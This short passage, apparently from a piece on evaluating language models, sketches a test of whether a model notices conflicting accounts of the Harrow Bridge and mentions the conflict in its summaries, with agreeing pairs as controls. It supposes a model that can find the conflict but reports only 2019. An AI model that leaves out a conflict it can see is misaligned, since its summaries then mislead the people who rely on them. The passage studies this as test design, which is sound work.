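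If a model recognised that the two sentences about the Harrow Bridge conflict but could not locate the conflict in the full documents, it would have trouble finding conflicts. If it located the conflict when asked but gave only 2019 in its summary, it would be failing to mention a conflict it can find. The test would also need pairs of accounts that agree, to measure how often the model reports a conflict where there is none.
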